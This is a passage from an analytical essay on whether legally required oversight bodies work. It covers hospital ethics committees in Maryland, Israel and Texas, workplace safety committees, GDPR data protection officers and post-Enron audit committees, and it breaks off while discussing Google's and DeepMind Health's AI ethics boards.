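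Nearly two decades later, *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2022) found that the national total had almost doubled, to about 68,000 consultations a year. The median hospital still did three. Much of the growth came from large hospitals, where the median had more than doubled. Consultants were no better educated than before, and the share of hospitals that formally evaluated their service had fallen from 28 to 19 percent. *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* (Fox, 2016) had described concerns that these services worked with little oversight and that bad ones might harm patients.

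Three cases a year is very few for a general hospital, where doctors and families must disagree more often than that. Some staff settle disputes themselves, and others find the service slow or think of it only for the most serious cases. Nobody has to bring a case, so a doctor who expects unwelcome advice can choose not to ask. IRBs don't have to wait for someone to consult them. They also have paid staff, because research money depends on them.

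An ethics committee's advice can still matter when it isn't binding. New York courts do not have to follow a committee's recommendation but may treat it as persuasive evidence, according to Albany Law School's Government Law Center. Hoffmann and Tarzian describe two lawsuits with different outcomes. In the 1980s, members of a California hospital's ethics committee supported doctors who were feeding Elizabeth Bouvia through a tube against her wishes. An appeals court ordered the tube's removal, holding that her right to refuse did not depend on a committee's approval. In the other case, the chair of an ethics committee at Massachusetts General Hospital endorsed an order not to resuscitate a patient, without consulting the patient's daughter, who had objected. The doctor withdrew the ventilator and the patient died. The daughter sued, and the jury sided with the hospital.

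In both cases the committee, or its chair, sided with the doctors. That may not be typical, because families sue over the decisions they lost, so disputes in which a committee persuaded a doctor to give way would rarely reach court.

The evidence on outcomes is mixed and thin. Howard Brody, who directed a medical humanities institute in Texas, said that if ethics committees were a drug, "they would not be approved". Some studies have linked consultation to shorter hospital stays and more satisfied families and staff, according to *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*. But a shorter stay can mean that a patient avoided pointless treatment or that the hospital got its way sooner.

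### Maryland made the committee compulsory

Maryland was the first state to require hospital ethics committees by statute, under an act that took effect in 1987. In 1990 the legislature extended the duty to nursing homes, which must have a committee or access to one. Each hospital's committee must include at least a doctor, a nurse, a social worker and the hospital's chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, so management is guaranteed a seat. Hospitals may choose to add clergy or people from the community.

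The act also requires the committee to try to tell patients and close relatives that they can ask for its help, to consult them and the treatment team, and to explain the basis of its advice, which goes into the medical record. Members who give advice in good faith are protected from lawsuits over it. This protection makes it easier for them to speak up, but a doctor can still ignore their advice.

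Maryland's neighbors Virginia and the District of Columbia had no such law. In 1989 and 1990, researchers at the University of Maryland surveyed committees in all three jurisdictions, and Diane Hoffmann published the comparison in 1991 as *Does Legislating Hospital Ethics Committees Make a Difference?* According to Hoffmann and Tarzian, about half of the committees surveyed had a community representative, and fewer than half had a lawyer or a bioethicist. In two of the three jurisdictions, most respondents said that the legal consequences of a recommendation influenced their committee a great deal.

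At least one of those two jurisdictions had no mandate, so fear of lawsuits can evidently make members think like lawyers even where no statute requires a committee. This is evidence against legal recognition being the only cause. The survey also came very soon after the Maryland act, when some of the state's committees had probably barely begun work. It is therefore better evidence of how hospitals set up a compulsory committee than of how such a committee behaves after ten years.

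Maryland later gave its committees power over some decisions. For example, if an unconscious man's two daughters have equal legal standing and disagree about ending his life support, the committee may decide between them. A doctor who follows its recommendation is protected from a claim that nobody gave valid consent. A doctor who thinks a family's choice breaches accepted standards of care must take the matter to the committee or to a court. These provisions give doctors a reason to call the committee that the original act did not give them.

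### Israel gave its committees binding powers

Israel's Patient's Rights Act of 1996 went much further than Maryland's law. It requires every medical institution to have an ethics committee. The head of the Ministry of Health, rather than the hospital, appoints the members to four-year terms. The chair must be a lawyer qualified to serve as a district court judge. The other members are two specialist doctors, a nurse, a psychologist or social worker, and a public or religious representative.

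The committee can make binding decisions in certain areas but can only advise in other disputes. Its binding decisions can allow a doctor to treat a competent patient who refuses treatment, keep information from a patient, or disclose medical information without the patient's consent to protect other people. To allow treatment against a patient's will, the committee must conclude that the patient has received the necessary information, that the treatment should bring a considerable improvement, and that the patient will probably consent afterwards.

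Israeli committees formally have much more independence in appointments and decisions than a typical American one. But when Wenger, Golan and colleagues surveyed general hospitals five years after the act for *Hospital ethics committees in Israel*, only a third had a committee. A third of the committees set up under the act had never met, and most had considered fewer than ten cases. Some tried to settle disputes, while others only issued rulings. Hospitals without a committee tended to have no other arrangement for handling ethical problems.

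In 2015 Israel's State Comptroller, the national auditor, reported that very few committees had met in recent years, and in 2018 the health ministry issued detailed rules on structure, procedure and training. Paz, Peled-Raz and colleagues (2026), in *From statutory mandate to institutional integration*, used a ministry survey from 2022 and 2023 to see what had changed. The share of hospitals with a statutory committee had risen from 71 percent in 2015 to 90 percent, and written records of meetings had become more common. But more than half of the institutions still had at most one meeting and one application a year, and 55 percent of members had no ethics training.

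After the ministry intervened, the number of statutory committee meetings at 42 institutions rose from 103 in 2016–2018 to 162 in 2019–2021. Applications to these committees rose only from 136 to 141, at a slightly smaller group of institutions, while applications to advisory committees rose from 91 to 122. Some of the extra meetings may have dealt with hospital policy or recurring problems, which could well be useful.

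The coronavirus pandemic fell within the later period and may have affected all of these figures. The hospitals also reported the figures themselves, to the ministry that had told them to improve, and 21 of the 73 institutions did not answer.

Demand is low partly because of the committees' powers. A doctor needs an Israeli committee mainly to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as treating a patient who has refused. If the doctor accepts the refusal, the committee has nothing to decide. A committee with binding power over rare events will have few cases however well it works.

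That can't be the whole explanation, because committees without such powers are also little used. Most Italian ethics committees received very few requests for consultation in 2016, according to *Clinical ethics consultation among Italian ethics committee*, although more than two-thirds had authority to provide it. Norway requires committees by law but leaves the decision with the doctor, and a centre at the University of Oslo coordinates and supports the committees. As a result, Norwegian committees are more alike than American ones, but that is little evidence of how often doctors take their advice.

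Paz and colleagues recommend training, protected time and a named contact person. They report that committees with trained members and a contact person were busier. This is plausible, but once they adjust for other factors, their estimates for training and for in-house ethics advisers are too imprecise to rule out chance. A hospital that already uses its committee is also more likely to train the members.

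In interviews that Paz and colleagues cite, committee members valued their autonomy from hospital managers, but it often meant only that the managers took no interest. Managers monitored the performance of other committees but not the ethics committee's. State appointment removed one way for the hospital to control its committee, but nothing gave the hospital a reason to send it cases.

### Texas made the procedure valuable to doctors

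The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 does give doctors such a reason. If a doctor refuses a family's request for treatment and completes the act's procedure, the doctor and the hospital are protected from civil suits, prosecution and professional discipline. The legislature rewrote much of the procedure in 2023, after nearly everyone involved had complained about it. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) mentions "hundreds of hours of negotiations". Texas Right to Life and a disability coalition supported the result, as well as the state's hospital and medical associations, according to the Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *SUPPORT HB 3162*.

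Imagine an unconscious man on a ventilator after a severe stroke. His daughter, who makes decisions for him, wants treatment to continue. His doctor thinks the ventilator is only prolonging his death. Under the current version of the Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code*, the dispute goes as follows:

1. The hospital tells the daughter in writing about the committee meeting, at least seven days ahead. It explains the procedure and gives her a list of providers who may be willing to take her father.
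2. She attends with close relatives and up to four other people, who may include a lawyer and another doctor. She can put her case, but she and the treating doctors must leave while the committee deliberates. Her father's doctor cannot be a member during the review.
3. The committee considers, among other things, whether the ventilator prolongs dying, causes pain that outweighs its benefit, or goes against the patient's documented wishes. It may not judge his quality of life. The daughter then receives a written decision with reasons.
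4. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital keeps treating the man for 25 days while staff help look for another hospital. The patient bears the cost of any transfer.
5. If nobody takes him, the doctor may withdraw the ventilator. The daughter can ask a court for more time, but the court may grant it only if there is a reasonable expectation of finding a willing provider.

Before September 2023, the same dispute could end much sooner. The hospital had to give only 48 hours' notice, according to the Texas Hospital Association's summary of the changes, and treatment had to continue for only ten days after the written decision.

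| If the committee meets and decides as early as the law allows | Before September 2023 | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter receives notice | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Committee meets and gives its decision | Day 2 | Day 7 |
| Last day on which the hospital must provide the ventilator | Day 12 | Day 32 |

The new 25-day period can also start later. If another hospital is more likely to accept the man once he has a breathing tube through the neck or a feeding tube through the abdomen, his current hospital may have to insert the tube first, and the period begins after that operation.

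Without the procedure, a doctor who turned off the ventilator against the daughter's wishes would risk a lawsuit, a licensing complaint and perhaps a criminal investigation. The committee's agreement, followed by the waiting period, removes all of these risks. The doctor and hospital are immune if they followed the steps, even if a court disagrees with their judgment about the patient. The daughter gains time, records, a hearing and a written explanation, but loses most of her power to threaten a lawsuit. She can ask a judge for more time, but the judge does not decide whether her father should stay on the ventilator.

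But the committee's decision can also help the daughter. If the committee disagrees with the doctor, the 25 days never begin and the procedure gives the doctor no protected way to stop treatment. A Texas committee has more power over a doctor than an advisory committee does, at least if its members are willing to use it. Under the hollowing-out account, immunity should turn a committee into a formality if it has no powers. Texas committees do have a power, but the procedure doesn't stop a hospital from filling them with its own staff.

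### What Texas hospitals must report

Since 2023, Texas hospitals have had to report each case to the state, which publishes yearly totals. The first report, Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025), covers September to December 2023 and contains no cases. This is almost no evidence either way, because hospitals have 180 days to report, so reports on even the earliest cases under the new law were not due until 2024.

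The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023) requires hospitals to report the patient's age group, sex, race and insurance status, whether the committee met, and what happened to the patient. They don't have to report whether the committee agreed with the doctor. The published totals must not identify a hospital, licensing agencies cannot use the reports for discipline, and nobody can use them in court against a doctor or hospital. These limits may make hospitals more candid, but they also mean that a regulator who suspected a committee of approving every refusal could do little with the reports.

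### Should the hospital's own committee decide?

The law professor Thaddeus Pope, who has surveyed the legislation on ethics committees, argues that the Texas procedure denies patients due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away life or liberty. Fairness normally requires adequate notice, a chance to be heard, a neutral decision-maker and some review of the result. Most of the decision-makers in Texas work for the hospital or depend on it for their practice, and the hospital may be losing money on the patient. Pope thinks they should meet standards closer to a court's if the legislature gives them a decision that would otherwise belong to a court.

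The 2023 amendments addressed much of the complaint about notice and hearings, but they left the choice of decision-maker to the hospital and did not add a review of the merits. Texas judges have taken the objection seriously. In 2020 a state appeals court ordered a Fort Worth hospital to keep treating Tinslee Lewis, a small child, while her mother challenged the hospital's decision on due-process grounds.

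There is some evidence that the choice of members affects what committees do. Hoffmann and Tarzian cite a critic who found that the hospital's own lawyer chaired some committees. They also cite a literature review that found that doctor-led discussions tend to focus on clinical matters and supporting the doctors, while those led by an ethicist from outside medicine are more likely to involve the family. This doesn't prove that hospital staff protect the hospital, since people with different training may notice different things, but the effect on the patient's family may be the same.

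Defenders of committees reply that courts would be worse because judges know little medicine, lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a patient may suffer through weeks of painful treatment during the case. Some judges agree. In a 1987 case about a woman in a nursing home, the New Jersey Supreme Court said that courts "are not the proper place" to resolve such personal problems. In 1990 the highest court in the District of Columbia called for another tribunal to make urgent treatment decisions, with limited judicial review. But soon after the Quinlan ruling, the highest court in Massachusetts held that questions of life and death needed the detachment of judges and that no other group should decide them.

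The argument about expertise is stronger on medicine than on ethics, because few committee members have training in ethics. A judge can also hear doctors as witnesses and treat the committee's opinion as evidence. A Texas dispute that goes through every step now takes at least a month, and an outside body need not be slower. In Ontario, an independent tribunal hears treatment disputes between doctors and families, and it must normally begin within a week of receiving an application.

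Pope has proposed a middle option, a committee shared by several hospitals, so that most members would not work for the hospital in the dispute. Maryland already allows joint committees, and New Jersey lets some institutions consult a regional one. In Alabama, when a patient has no known relatives, the doctor and the hospital's ethics committee may decide together to end life support, but the hospital must first notify a state department, which can take part in the review. A shared committee would go further than Alabama's rule because it would change who votes. Its members could still sympathise with fellow doctors, and they would know less about the ward.

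### Which form of recognition made a difference

A legal duty to have a committee had little effect by itself. Many Israeli hospitals ignored the duty for years, while American hospitals set up committees in large numbers without a general statute requiring them. Closer supervision in Israel coincided with more committees, more meetings and better records, much as closer supervision of IRBs improved their paperwork. Binding powers and state appointment did not bring committees many cases, because doctors seldom needed what the committees could give them.

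Immunity gives doctors a stronger reason to consult a committee, because they gain legal protection if it agrees with them. The Texas reports cannot show whether immunity has led to more cases, because the duty to file reports began 24 years after the act. Maryland's later provisions rely on the same incentive, so comparing caseloads there before and after they took effect would be a better test.

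Hearing more cases would not by itself make a committee more independent. Immunity may encourage doctors to bring cases to the committee, but it also gives the hospital an interest in what the committee decides, and in Texas the hospital still chooses the members. The most useful thing to know about these committees is therefore how often members refuse doctors' requests, and Texas could find out by adding one question to the form that hospitals already submit.

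## Do committees required by law work as well as chosen ones?

Workplace safety committees are easier to judge than IRBs or hospital ethics committees because compensation boards count the injuries that keep people off work. Ontario's records are especially useful because the province first encouraged employers to set up joint worker-manager committees and later required it.

### Ontario before and after the duty

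A 1976 act in Ontario encouraged workplaces to form joint committees, and a 1978 act made them compulsory in many workplaces with 20 or more workers. Members inspect the workplace, investigate accidents and make recommendations, which management can reject. *Canada* (Bernard, 1995), a chapter on the country's joint committees, reports an official survey of more than 3,000 Ontario workplaces that traced when each had formed its committee.

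| Share of workplaces with a committee by | All with 20 or more workers | Without a union | With a union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 26% | 14% | 34% |
| 1978 | 37% | 22% | 48% |
| 1980 | 65% | 52% | 75% |
| 1984 | 93% | 88% | 96% |

The share of workplaces with committees was already rising before the law required them, so the law can't have caused all of the growth. But committees were rare in non-union workplaces until the requirement, and by 1980 about half of those workplaces had one. Israel's hospitals were much slower to comply with a similar requirement.

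Lewchuk, Robb and Walters (1996), in *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees*, tested whether the change reduced lost-time accidents, which are those that keep someone away from work. They used individual firms' compensation records from 1976 to 1989, which begin before the change and continue for about a decade after it. They also distinguished workplaces where management and labour had some sympathy for running safety together from those where either side resisted.

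Accident rates fell significantly at the sympathetic workplaces. Where managers or workers resisted, the duty appears to have had little effect. An average for the whole province would have hidden this difference.

According to the history *Accidents and Apathy*, British employers argued in the 1960s that a legal duty would undermine voluntary efforts and encourage firms to do only the legal minimum. Yet a 1964 survey found fewer safety committees in the largest firms than in 1956, despite a government campaign to increase the number. In Ontario, a legal duty evidently did not harm committees where both sides were willing to use them, but it did little to persuade unwilling firms.

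The study did not randomly assign firms to be sympathetic or hostile, and a sympathetic firm may also have bought safer machinery in the same years. Tracking accident rates over time accounts for permanent differences, such as a sawmill being more dangerous than an office, but not for other improvements made at the same time as a committee was introduced. The 1978 act also recognised each worker's right to refuse dangerous work, so some of the fall in accidents may be due to that right.

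Lost-time accidents are also an imperfect measure. A manager can reduce the count by giving an injured worker light duties instead of time off. An active committee can increase it by encouraging workers to report injuries they would otherwise have kept quiet about, which would make the committee look less useful than it is. The causes of changes in safety are even harder to establish over a longer period. *Profits First, Safety Second (2022)* accepts that Canadian workplaces are safer than they were 50 years ago, but argues it is unclear how much of this is due to the country's safety system.

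### What the compulsory committees were missing

The official survey that Bernard reports helps explain why a committee could exist for years without reducing accidents. Only about 22 percent of workplaces with a committee appeared to comply fully with the act. The law expected workers or their union to choose the worker members, but in 35 percent of committees management had appointed them or picked them from volunteers. Workers had elected the members in just under a third of committees.

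Management and worker members both thought that management had more influence in 25 to 35 percent of committees. They thought workers had more influence in only about 10 percent, and those committees tended to be more successful. This makes sense for committees that only advise, because management already decides whether to act on their recommendations, so a committee that management also dominates adds very little.

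Committees in non-union workplaces had weaker links to the workforce. In 38 percent of non-union workplaces with a committee, the worker members never reported to a meeting of workers, compared with 18 percent where there was a union. Some critics also worried about what they called company capture, in which worker members hear so much about the firm's costs that they come to accept management's reasons for leaving a hazard alone. An outsider may then think the committee has matured when it has only become quieter.

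Regulators rarely checked whether the committee rules were followed, and penalties for breaking them were extremely rare across Canada. In British Columbia, employers had to send the minutes of committee meetings to the compensation board, but they seldom did. The advisory council that commissioned the Ontario survey warned that an undeveloped committee would lead to "self-deception" rather than self-regulation.

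Still, about 56 percent of the managers and 59 percent of the workers on the committees rated their committee's safety record as good. They were judging their own work, so the ratings are weak evidence about accidents, but they do suggest that many committees were active. At Bell Canada, studies by joint committees concluded that monitoring each employee's performance caused harmful stress. The worker members then persuaded the company to stop the monitoring, which the union had failed to achieve through bargaining.

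Ontario strengthened the committees in 1990. Managers had to answer recommendations in writing within 21 days, and employers had to pay to train at least one worker and one manager on each committee. If the trained members from both sides agreed that work was dangerous, they could stop it. If they disagreed, work went on and an inspector came. An early draft of the law would have let the trained worker member stop work alone, but the government dropped that provision under pressure from business.

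Employers fought almost as hard over training. A new agency run jointly by employers and unions proposed courses of one to three weeks, depending on the industry. Five of the nine employer representatives on its board then resigned. Employers probably would not have fought so hard over courses they thought would make no difference, though they were also objecting to the cost and to being outvoted.

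Experience in British Columbia suggests that committees can go a long time without basic training. The province made committees compulsory in 1977. In 2000, an agency run by health unions and employers gave 1,206 committee members a one-day course. *The Design and Evaluation of a Joint Health and Safety Committee Education* (Ostry and Yassi, 2004) reports a later survey that asked 617 of them to compare their committee before and after the course. The share who gave a high score to the committee's understanding of its role rose from 23 percent before the course to 73 percent after it, and the share who gave a high score for identifying hazards rose from 32 to 72 percent.

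These figures probably exaggerate what one day of training can do. People were recalling events from many months earlier, nobody surveyed an untrained group for comparison, and members who had left the committee didn't take part. Even so, strikingly few members thought their committee had understood its job more than 20 years after the law required it.

### Why a mandate looks better in advance than it proves

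Firms that choose to set up committees may be safer for other reasons. Legislators often overlook this selection effect when they decide to require committees because firms that already have them are safer. An invented example shows how large the resulting mistake can be.

Suppose a province has 100 firms of the same size. Fifty are willing to work with a committee; 25 of these have set one up, and 25 have not got round to it. The other 50 firms are unwilling and have more dangerous working practices. A committee prevents one accident a year in a willing firm and none in an unwilling firm. The province then makes committees compulsory.

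| Invented firms | Number of firms | Yearly accidents per firm before the law | Yearly accidents per firm after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, already had a committee | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Willing, had no committee | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| Unwilling, had no committee | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| Total accidents in all firms | 100 | 625 | 600 |

Before the law takes effect, firms with a committee have four accidents a year each. The 75 firms without one have seven each, or 525 in total. A legislator who compares these rates will expect a committee to prevent three accidents a year in every firm that lacks one, or 225 in total.

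The law prevents 25 accidents, one in each willing firm that had no committee. The forecast is nine times too high because most of the difference between the firms came from how they already worked. The unwilling firms now have committees but still have as many accidents as before.

Accidents fell by a fifth in the willing firms that gained a committee, so the fall of only 4 percent in the total after the law does not show that committees are useless. If inspectors could get half of the unwilling firms to use their committees properly, and this prevented one accident in each, the law's benefit would double. Lewchuk and colleagues found a similar pattern, though real firms do not divide so neatly into willing and unwilling.

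### Later studies of safety committees

Selection can also work the other way. Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms with a certified joint committee a 5 percent discount on their workers' compensation insurance. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) found that firms with higher injury rates were more likely to join, as were large firms and those in dangerous industries. These firms pay more for insurance, so they have more to gain from a discount. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore make the committees look worse than they are.

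To deal with this, the researchers compared each group of participants with firms that had a similar estimated probability of joining. Injury rates fell no faster among participants. But among the firms that the state had audited, injuries fell more where compliance was good, and they did fall at firms that trained their committee members as required. In an earlier version of the study, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) concluded that the programme probably prevents injuries when firms carry it out, but that too few did so to affect the overall result.

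This second comparison also has a selection problem, because a firm that trains its committee may be improving safety in other ways. The first comparison is more reliable, and it shows that paying firms to have a committee did not get enough of them to run one properly. A firm that skipped the training could still receive the discount unless somebody checked.

Other American results are also mixed. Ostry and Yassi describe a study of 113 manufacturers in Maine in which committees were associated with a small decrease in lost-time injuries. Among 127 large manufacturers in Massachusetts, having a committee did not reduce the number of safety complaints. Interviews at 13 of the Massachusetts firms suggested that committees did better when their members considered them effective.

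A much-quoted British study estimated that manufacturing plants with joint committees had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than plants without them. Researchers who later repeated the analysis on the same survey could not reproduce this result. The original analysis used about 40 variables on 432 plants, so reclassifying a few plants could change the result. Only unionised workplaces had a legal right to demand a committee at the time, and workers may be more likely to join a union where the work is dangerous. The repeat analysis gave some support to the idea that management should not handle safety alone, but it could not show which kind of committee works best.

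Unions seem to affect whether people use a committee to enforce the law. In the two years after Oregon made committees compulsory in 1991, enforcement by safety inspectors became considerably stronger in unionised workplaces but rose only slightly in others, although both had the same duty. *Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19* cites research finding that committees work best when worker members have union support, time for training and a clear way to take an unresolved problem further, for instance to an inspector.

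Weil, in *Individual Rights and Collective Agents* (2004), explains why a union helps. Few workers will report a hazard alone, because they bear all the risk of annoying the employer while everyone shares the benefit. A representative can solve this if it shares the workers' interests, can gather and spread information efficiently, and can protect people from retaliation. A union usually meets all three conditions. A statute can give a non-union committee access to information and forbid reprisals, but if managers choose the worker members, its members have little reason to press the workers' case.

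### When judges accept the structure as proof

An unwilling employer has even less reason to make an internal body effective if courts give it credit for having one. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues analysed 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 to see how judges treated structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. They looked for deference, meaning that a judge inferred fair treatment from the presence of a structure without seriously asking whether it worked.

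Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the person suing had little clout, and when the case depended on something a judge could not observe directly, such as an employer's motive. Edelman and colleagues call the process behind this deference legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates shape what the law means.

The process starts with a statute that forbids discrimination but gives employers little guidance on preventing it. Personnel managers and consultants fill the gap with policies and complaint procedures. These spread until most large employers have them, and people inside the organisations start to equate them with compliance. Employers' lawyers then cite them in court, and eventually judges cite them in their opinions. Other employers learn from those opinions which policies and procedures they need.

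A warehouse worker might sue after managers pass her over for promotion because of her race. In its defense, the company might point to its equal-opportunity policy and internal appeals panel. A careful judge would ask how many complaints the panel had heard, how often it had ruled against a manager, and what happened to the people who complained. A deferential judge would take the panel's existence as a sign that the company treats its staff fairly, even if the panel had never upheld a complaint.

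If courts accept the panel without asking these questions, a weak panel protects the company as well as a strong one. The weak panel is also cheaper and never overrules a manager. It may even be safer in court, because a panel that upholds complaints leaves records that the next person to sue can use. An employer who cares about fairness may still want a strong panel, but one who cares only about legal risk has a reason to prefer a weak one. People who expect legal recognition to weaken internal bodies would predict this.

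Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same collection of opinions to see who won. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of such structures. The pattern was especially strong among liberal judges, so sympathy for employers probably doesn't fully explain it. But some judges may have decided for the employer on other grounds, such as the weakness of the worker's case, and mentioned the structures as extra support. The opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle.

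No statute gave employers this benefit, but the Supreme Court recognised something close to it in two 1998 decisions. Employers could defend themselves against some claims of harassment by supervisors if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the worker had unreasonably failed to use their complaint procedure. When judges decide whether an employer took reasonable care, they can examine how the procedure works. Whether the defence encourages effective procedures or merely well-written ones depends on how often they do so.

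### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, protects the internal overseers it requires much better than Ontario's first committee law did. Article 37 requires a data protection officer in public authorities and in organisations whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer is one person rather than a committee, and can be an employee or an outside contractor.

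Under Article 38, the organisation must involve the data protection officer properly and in good time in everything concerning personal data, and provide the resources the job needs. To protect the officer's independence, it may not give instructions on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest. Under Article 39, the officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance and serves as the contact for the data protection authority.

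Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a software company, and the officer advises that this would be illegal. The officer has no veto, so the hospital can go ahead anyway. But the officer can consult the authority, and if the authority investigates, the hospital will have to explain why it ignored the advice. The regulation relies on this outside pressure to give the advice some weight.

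The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, reported on the system in January 2024. Twenty-five authorities took part in a coordinated survey and received more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers. Most officers said that they had the necessary knowledge, that they received no instructions on how to do their work, and that their organisation generally followed their advice. These results are better than they would be if organisations met the requirement only on paper.

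The board also found familiar gaps. Some organisations had no officer although the law required one. Some officers lacked resources, training or some of the tasks the regulation assigns to them, had conflicting duties, or did not report to top management. The replies may well understate these problems, because organisations have reason to be careful when answering their own regulator. If managers ask for advice only when they expect to agree with it, officers may also sincerely believe that managers follow their advice.

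Conflicts of interest are common because a part-time data protection officer usually has another job in the organisation. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit, and so had to check decisions made in those departments. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in the X-FAB Dresden case that an officer has a conflict if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data.

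The regulation protects an officer only from being dismissed for doing the job, and an employer rarely gives that as the reason. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its officer, saying it was reorganising and would outsource the work. The officer challenged the decision under German law, which allows an employer to dismiss such an officer only for a serious cause. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that member states may offer this stronger protection, provided it does not keep an unqualified or ineffective officer in place. Under the EU rule alone, the officer would have had to show that the reorganisation was a pretext.

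### Audit committees after Sarbanes-Oxley

An audit committee is a group of company directors who oversee the accounts and the outside auditor. Since 1978, the New York Stock Exchange has required US companies listed there to have one. The energy company Enron had one when it collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. The committee's chair was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. Enron was paying another member $72,000 a year for consulting.

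Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Members of a listed company's audit committee may no longer accept consulting fees from the company. The committee, rather than management, hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It can also hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and must let employees raise concerns about the accounts anonymously. An exchange must refuse or remove a company that does not comply. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, supervises the system.

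Mark Beasley and colleagues interviewed 42 audit committee members for *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009) to find out whether the committees monitored the accounts in substance or only as a ceremony. Many members were trying to monitor effectively and avoided joining committees that looked ceremonial. But the interviews contained signs of both substance and ceremony, and practice varied between committees and between tasks. People are not the best judges of their own diligence, and because the interviews were all held after the act, they cannot show how much had changed.

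Outside auditors deal with both the committee and management, so they can compare how committees worked before and after the act. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright published interviews with auditors in 2002 and again in 2010. In the earlier interviews, many auditors described committees as too weak or ill-informed to help them in a dispute with management. The later group found committees much more active, knowledgeable and powerful. But they also said that management still strongly influenced which audit firm the company hired or dismissed, even though the act gives that decision to the committee.

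The act also required chief executives to certify the accounts personally and companies to assess their internal financial controls, and it created a public body to inspect audit firms. Directors had also just seen the damage to the reputations of Enron's board. The new rules for audit committees can therefore explain only part of the improvement, although the auditors' accounts are consistent with the rules having helped.

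### When a required body did more than exist

Ontario's safety committees, the EU's data protection officers and American audit committees were all compulsory, but the law gave them very different positions.

| | Ontario safety committee under the 1978 act | EU data protection officer | US audit committee since 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer | Management chooses its own members, and workers or their union should choose the rest | The organisation | The company's board, from directors who meet a legal test of independence |
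| Access to information | Inspections and accident investigations | A right to early involvement | Its own advisers, reports from the auditor, anonymous complaints |
| Power over the host | Can recommend | Can advise and contact the authority | Hires, pays and oversees the auditor |
| Outside supervision | Government inspectors, who rarely penalised firms over committees | Data protection authorities, which can fine | Regulator and stock exchange, which can remove a company from the market |

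Audit committees have the most useful power of the three because companies need them to use it every year. A listed company must publish audited accounts, and only the committee can hire the auditor. So managers can't bypass the committee by not bringing it cases, as doctors in Israel can with a hospital ethics committee. They can still influence its choice of auditor, but they have to persuade it. A safety committee could gain a similar position if, for example, a factory needed its signature before starting a new production line.

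The audit committee's members also come from outside management. In Ontario and Oregon, unions gave some safety committees support that the employer did not control, while other committees under the same laws had no such support. Data protection officers usually work alone, so they rely on protection from dismissal and on the data protection authority. These may be enough when the authority is interested in the case, but they help much less in an everyday disagreement with a manager who also decides the officer's budget.

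Nearly all the better results for safety committees involve training, although careful employers are more likely to provide it. Training is probably one of the cheaper things a legislature could require, and an inspector can easily check whether it took place. It is harder to check whether a committee changed anything. An inspector would need to compare the committee's recommendations with what management did afterwards, and a judge would need to make the same comparison for an employer's complaints panel.

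Supervision of committees also has to last. According to Bernard, Saskatchewan's labour department actively promoted and monitored safety committees for about ten years after they became compulsory in 1972, but became much less active when the government changed in the early 1980s. *Why is Alberta Making Workplaces Less Safe?* (Barnetson, Cake and colleagues, 2021) argued that new safety rules, coming only three years after an earlier set of changes, would make joint committees less effective. Employers who expect such reversals have little reason to do more than keep a committee in existence.

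## Would legal status have saved technology companies' ethics boards?

No law required technology companies to create or keep ethics boards or advisory councils. Four of these bodies ended publicly between 2018 and 2022. The companies and former members have published enough about each to ask whether a legal duty would have changed the outcome.

### Google's council ended before it met

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outside experts. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider hard questions arising under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to hold four council meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

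The council could only offer opinions. Google had not promised to consult it about any particular product or to follow its advice. 9to5Google (2019) noted that the company already had internal groups for such questions, including a council of senior executives that handled the most difficult ones.

The conflict was about the council's members, who included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying it couldn't function as planned "in the current environment".

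Google's council achieved nothing because it never met. Its end is also poor evidence that companies abolish boards that refuse them something, because Google had not yet asked it for an opinion.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers foresaw the problem

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health unit in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of sudden kidney damage. Streams used patient records from the National Health Service (NHS), and many people worried that Google would gain access to them. DeepMind therefore announced a panel of independent reviewers when it announced the unit.

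The panel began without rules. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman personally picked the members, who worked unpaid. They had £50,000 for expenses, secretarial help and outside studies. When they spent £59,315, DeepMind agreed to increase the budget.

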